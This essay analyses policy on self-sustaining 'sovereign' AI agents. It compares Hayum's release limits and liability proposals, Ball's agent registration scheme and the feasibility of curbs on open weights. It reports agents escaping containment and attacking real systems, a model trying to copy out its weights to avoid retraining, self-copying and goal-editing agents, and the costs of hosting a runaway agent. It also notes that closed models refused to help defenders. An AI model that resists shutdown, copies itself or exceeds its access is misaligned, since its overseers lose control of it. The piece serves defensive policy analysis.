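The victims are missing too. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four leading AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. OpenAI told the Australian government about one breach 84 days after it happened, and many organisations delete their logs after 90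 days. Mitiga has a commercial interest in worried customers, but the six-day margin is a fair reason to want faster notice. Ordinary companies that use agents can, however, turn to the guidance on adopting them that CISA (2026) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published in May.

The October practices create no legal duty, though lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. In a negligence case, that could help someone harmed by an agent a large company left running. A hobbyist could reply that the agencies wrote the practices for laboratories. CISA said they were meant particularly for unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and a published model on a rented server has already been released.

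## Proposals to limit releases, register agents or strengthen defences

The October practices do not constrain someone who starts an agent on a rented server and then abandons it. Several writers have proposed going further. Ben Hayum of CNAS wants limits on the release of open-weight models and liability for people who set agents loose. Dean Ball thinks nobody can prevent such agents from appearing, and wants to register them. Other writers doubt that limits on releases can work while any capable developer anywhere keeps publishing weights.

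### What Hayum means by a sovereign agent

Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, published around the start of November 2026, shares its title with the paper by Hu and Rong but covers agents that escape control by any means, on or off a blockchain. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, gives Hayum's main definitions. Persistent and sovereign agents both run outside human control, but a persistent agent has a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival without any end point.

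Hayum uses seven capabilities to define two levels of sovereignty. An agent has "minimal" sovereignty if it can keep its model hosted and change its own goals. "Expanded" sovereignty adds acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. By this standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent.

Hayum's definition differs from Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign agent, which covers its own costs but never changes the top-level goal a person gave it. An Automaton that supported itself for years under its original instruction could meet Qu and colleagues' definition but not Hayum's minimum.

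Changing goals may be the easier half of that minimum to meet. OpenClaw agents can already edit their own instruction files. Hermes, an AI agent that produces a blog from a server in someone's house, counted itself as having this capability because it had added a recovery procedure to its own job description. Adding a procedure is much less than choosing a new purpose, so a laboratory would need a stricter test before it could use the category. Hermes did not meet the hosting requirement, because its owner runs the model and pays for the electricity.

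Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*. Each has a rough precedent, though none of the agents involved became sovereign.

| How it happens | Nearest recorded case | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the agent to survive | ChaosGPT's instruction to attain immortality | The operator |
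| Someone gives it a task too long or too hard to finish | The Kimi agent Flux, which scheduled a job to check for messages indefinitely | The operator, by setting a deadline or a spending cap |
| It concludes that staying in existence is the best way to do its task | Claude 3 Opus trying to copy out its weights to avoid retraining | The developer, through training and tests |

Ball relies mostly on strengthening defences. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that any capable agent with a long-term objective, even one without consciousness or a wish to live, may find it rational to protect its computing power, money and copies, because losing them would make that objective harder to achieve.

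Hayum writes that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." His evidence includes disclosures in the summer of 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during hacking tests and attacked real systems. OpenAI's agents never had to find their own hosting, however, so they are poor evidence about that capability. The minimal version of a sovereign agent is probably possible today if someone funds it in advance, since a wallet with $13,000 would rent an A100 for a year and the agent could edit its own goals during that time. There is much less evidence for the expanded version, as Sami's earnings fell far short of its costs and Palisade's self-copying agents faced no defenders.

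### What Hayum recommends

Hayum makes eight recommendations. Hermes and Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian news report, describe these among them:

- Leading developers should name sovereign agents as a risk in their safety frameworks and test for them.
- Developers and government agencies should build air-gapped testbeds, which have no connection to outside networks, and kill switches.
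- Lawmakers should require transparency and incident reports.
- Government and industry should form a joint group modelled on the Conficker Working Group.
- New laws should protect key systems through identity checks, cybersecurity and payment rules.
- The United States should lead an international effort to limit releases of open-weight models.
- Congress should make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm.

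The case for testing is strongest for open-weight models, because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model after release can still withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped self-copying as a trigger for extra safeguards, so this recommendation would reverse their recent direction.

Incident reports would help only if people could compare them. Eurasia Review published a proposal for a common record of near misses, which would state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the available evidence, how people contained it and the effects. Hermes mentions reported escapes at the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, which are hard to compare with the American cases without such a record. But nobody will report an agent they released on purpose, so the reports would mostly cover accidents at companies.

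The Conficker group only contained the worm, although Hermes describes the worm as defeated. The group still suits Hayum's aims as a model, because he argues that the United States must prepare for prevention to fail and limit what sovereign agents can then do. A joint group for agents would need to include hosting companies, stablecoin issuers and mail providers, and its members would have to agree in advance how quickly each must act on a complaint.

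### Making people liable for the agents they release

A rule that made operators pay for harm even without proof of intent would cover those who say the agent invented the fraud by itself. Liability might also deter the well-funded people who told Ball they plan to release swarms, since they have money to lose and have already talked about their plans.

The recommendation's reach depends on who counts as having released the agent, which could be the operator who started it, the programmer who published the harness, or the company that published the weights. Novosti describes the recommendation as covering people who develop or launch sovereign agents, which seems to include people like Sigil Wen, who launched Automaton. If courts extended it to the developers of open-weight models, it would act as an indirect ban on releasing them, because no company could insure itself against everything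 a downloader might do.

Rules that apply only to operators work only when the operator can be identified. Qu and colleagues compare the release of a self-sovereign agent to the early days of Bitcoin, whose creator used a false name and has never been reliably identified. Liability could also discourage operators from coming forward. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did so anonymously after six days, and a law that made operators pay for all the damage their agents cause would have given them a reason to keep quiet. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by lowering the damages for owners who stop their agent and report it promptly.

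### Whether limits on open weights could work

An essay from early 2025, written about a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, sets out most of the difficulties. Its author considers open-source software one of humanity's great public goods and was not calling for a ban. When the author asked researchers who study AI control about open models, most saw loss of control as a problem for the leading companies. On that view, the companies would encounter dangerous behaviour first and warn everyone, and governments would then prevent similar models from being published.

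The author doubted every step, because companies might keep quiet, researchers had no agreed standard for a serious warning, some developers would publish weights whatever happened, and no government had promised to stop them. The first doubt proved wrong when four companies disclosed escapes in the summer of 2026, but events have supported the others. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and no government intervened.

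The essay gives several reasons why a global limit would be hard to enforce:

- It would have to cover every country with a capable developer, because companies could move their work to any country left out.
- Governments would have less than a year between the first sign of a dangerous ability in closed models and its arrival in open ones. The estimates made in 2026 put the lag at about three to seven months.
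- Weights leak. In 2023 Meta shared a Llama model with selected researchers, and a copy was on the forum 4chan within a week.
- Stopping people from copying a file would take harsh penalties and intrusive surveillance, and decades of law against pirated films have not managed it.

A single developer outside an agreement to limit releases could undermine it by publishing a sufficiently capable model. If five such developers each had an independent 20% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or roughly 67%.

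Those five chances would not be independent if the developers answered to the same government. The best open-weight models in 2026, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, come from China. A limit adopted only in the United States would therefore not cover them, while a Chinese limit would stop most new releases of the strongest models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing certainly could stop its companies, so officials must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable risks. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains this tolerance partly as a hedge against American export bans on computing hardware.

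On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry took a step that could lead to limits on releases, proposing to add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for the other 26, and exporters must register transfers immediately, before the list is final. The ministry's stated reasons include keeping AI under human control.

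Accounts differ on which models China's draft export controls would cover. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, any one of four conditions would be enough: training on important Chinese data, training with 10²⁶ operations, having two trillion weights, or ranking among the world's top ten. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, size or ranking would matter only for models also trained on important data, meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Under the second reading, the draft would cover far fewer models. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, so Chinese companies may be able to go on publishing weights much as before.

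Even a strict limit on releases would miss the models that suit a runaway agent best. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 18 H100 processors at half a byte per weight. Renting those processors at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $1,080 a day, so an agent with $500 could host the model for eleven hours. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four machines in Palisade's test, has about 1/74 as many weights as the two-trillion threshold and runs on a single A100 for $36 a day. Most agents would reach a model the size of K3 by paying a company that hosts it, and that company can refuse them.

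### Testing models before release

Another approach is to decide case by case how a developer may release a model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for risks including loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. This would avoid treating a model as dangerous because of where it was made. It would also give a clear rule to cloud companies, some of which already sell access to Chinese models. But it would govern only sales, so an operator could still rent a bare machine and load a model that had failed.

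A separate article in Just Security argues that partial limits on open models would not fully contain them, and that officials should match the mode of release to each model's risk. A developer could publish the weights in full, share them with vetted researchers, or offer access only through its own servers. The developer can shut off access only in the last case, and the Llama leak shows how quickly sharing weights with researchers can lead to full publication.

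Tests before release also miss abilities that people add later. A commenter on the 2025 essay pointed to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply retrain it on about 1,000 worked examples to reason through problems at length, which nobody had known how to do at its release. The commenter concluded that limits should depend on how much computing went into a model instead of on what it can do on release day. Such limits would miss some capable models, because small models keep improving. Another commenter wanted the line drawn before models can replicate and adapt in the wild. Qwen and Gemma models have already made working copies of themselves in the laboratory, so anyone drawing that line would have to specify conditions closer to those on real networks.

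The argument for a late limit is that it would hold runaway agents near their present ability while defenders improved. If China and the United States both stopped new releases tomorrow, agents would have to rely on GLM-5.3, Gemma 4 and whatever people could add to them by further training. Closed models would keep improving, widening the gap between defenders and agents each month. The limit would also hurt everyone else who uses open weights. Shivam lists benefits for businesses, including control over their data, lower running costs and the freedom to adapt a model. Many users of open weights are in India and other countries that would have no say in the agreement.

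### Ball's case for registering agents

Ball thinks these proposals come too late. He calls self-sovereign agents inevitable and writes that neither a ban on open source nor any other regulation will solve the problem. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, according to the Jamestown Foundation. He expects to be accused of hyping the danger to shut down open-weight competitors, and points out that he opposes a ban on open source. A reader of Hyperdimensional suspected instead that people who work at AI companies find it convenient to call the danger inevitable. If others accepted that it was inevitable, OpenAI would indeed face somewhat less pressure to prevent escapes.

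Ball's argument leaves more room for prevention than the word "inevitable" suggests. Someone will probably release an agent that supports itself for a while, but he says it is deeply unclear how many such agents there will be, and that the number depends partly on whether operating independently is profitable. Limits on releases, identity checks and takedowns could all reduce that number, even if they could never bring it to zero.

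Ball opposes a ban on the agents themselves because, if no lawful business may deal with a self-sovereign agent, it can pay its bills only through crime, much as the war on drugs handed the trade to criminals. He wants each agent to have a permanent, unique identification number, comparable to an American's Social Security number. In most dealings, the number would lead back to the person responsible for the agent. An agent without an owner would have a number identifying it as ownerless. It could trade lawfully until it committed a crime, after which others could blacklist it and freeze its assets.

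People would need identifiers too, because otherwise an agent could pass as a human. Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech, so a website might confirm that an account belongs to a person without learning which person. He would not allow anonymity for customers who rent large amounts of computing power. He would also bar agents without owners from buying property or operating heavy machinery, at least by default. He admits that nobody is close to building such a system, and he doubts that the federal government could lead the work.

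Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* describes an earlier proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before deployment, so that outsiders could trace their behaviour. This works best when a company deploys the agent and can be told to attach the ID. Ball's proposal also covers agents that no one is responsible for.

### Agents that refuse a number

If an agent refuses an identifier, rules requiring one can restrict it only by making the people and companies it deals with turn away customers without one. How well that works depends on what the agent needs from them.

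An agent needs only one host, so if 95 of every 100 hosting companies check identifiers, it can still rent from the other five. Its income is more vulnerable, because it shrinks with every customer who refuses to deal with agents without identifiers. Suppose an agent renting an A100 GPU for $1.50 an hour breaks even, and four fifths of its customers then refuse. Its income falls to 30 cents an hour, so it loses $1.20 an hour and exhausts a $500 reserve in about 17 days.

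This pressure would not affect an agent that supports itself by theft, since its victims do not check registration, or one whose owner pays for everything. A harassment agent running on its owner's home computer, for example, needs neither customers nor a hosting company. Agents could also borrow registration numbers from willing or careless people, just as criminals now move money through other people's bank accounts. A blacklisted agent could start a copy and register it as new, unless registration were expensive.

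To deal with copies, Ball suggests attaching the identifier to the model or model family instead of the individual agent. If agents running on one model committed enough crimes, every ownerless agent using that model would be blacklisted. He thinks AI agents will soon do most research at AI companies, and that this rule would give them a reason to make their successors behave well. The scheme would work badly for open-weight models, because anyone could commit crimes with a rival's model to get it blacklisted, or retrain a model slightly and present it as a different one. Sealed hardware wouldn't solve the retraining problem, because it can prove which program a machine is running but not whether a retrained Qwen should count as the same model.

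Ball's incentive argument also conflicts with his forecast that competition will push agents' lawful pay down to subsistence. If he is right about pay, permission to trade lawfully is worth little to them. Suppose an agent earns 10 cents an hour after costs from lawful work, or $876 a year, and $1.50 an hour from fraud. In about 24 days, fraud would earn it as much as a year of lawful work. For lawful work to be the better choice over a year, blacklisting would have to catch the agent sooner than that or freeze most of what it had taken. By comparison, police took nearly two and a half years to shut down the Emotet botnet.

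A register would help most with neglected agents, whose owners are reachable and would mostly comply. With one, Scott Shambaugh could have looked up a number and written to the person responsible for MJ Rathbun on the first day. A register would help less with abandoned agents, although a host that traced a number to a dead owner would at least know that nobody was going to object to a shutdown.

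Hayum and Ball agree more than their headlines suggest. The identity and payment checks Hayum wants would provide the enforcement that Ball's register lacks, and Ball thinks deliberately releasing an autonomous agent may one day be a crime. But Hayum wants fewer open-weight models released, while Ball says one could plausibly argue for more, to strengthen people's self-defence.

### Whether open models help defenders more

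The best evidence for Ball's position is that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after closed models refused to help. No one can withdraw an open-weight model during an emergency, and a defender can use it without sending stolen data to another company.

A control researcher who commented on the 2025 essay made a related argument that doesn't depend on open weights. The researcher argued that some developers will build AI systems without safeguards whatever others do, so it is better if the most powerful developers have well-controlled models that can defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. This favours the developers with the strongest models, which have been closed.

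Defenders and agents can both use open-weight models, so the balance between them depends on who actually uses them. Hugging Face had engineers, logs and automatic monitoring, and a better model would help such an organisation find an intruder sooner. But an agent looking for a machine to run on would do better to choose an idle university computer or a household device that nobody updates, and the owners of those machines would not be running a defensive model. Some owners never removed Conficker from their machines, even though removal tools were free.

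Another commenter on the essay thought computing power would matter more than access to weights. Getting instructions from a model takes little computing power, but running many capable agents takes a lot of hardware, which a weak group can't download. Large defenders have more hardware than a runaway agent is likely to rent. That advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable, and it doesn't help people whose machines are unprotected.

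Developers of closed models could weaken the argument for open weights by giving verified incident responders the access that Hugging Face lacked. They would need to arrange this before the next attack, because an engineer dealing with a break-in doesn't have time to wait for a credentials check. A hospital or ministry that isn't allowed to send its data to an outside company would still need a model it can run itself.
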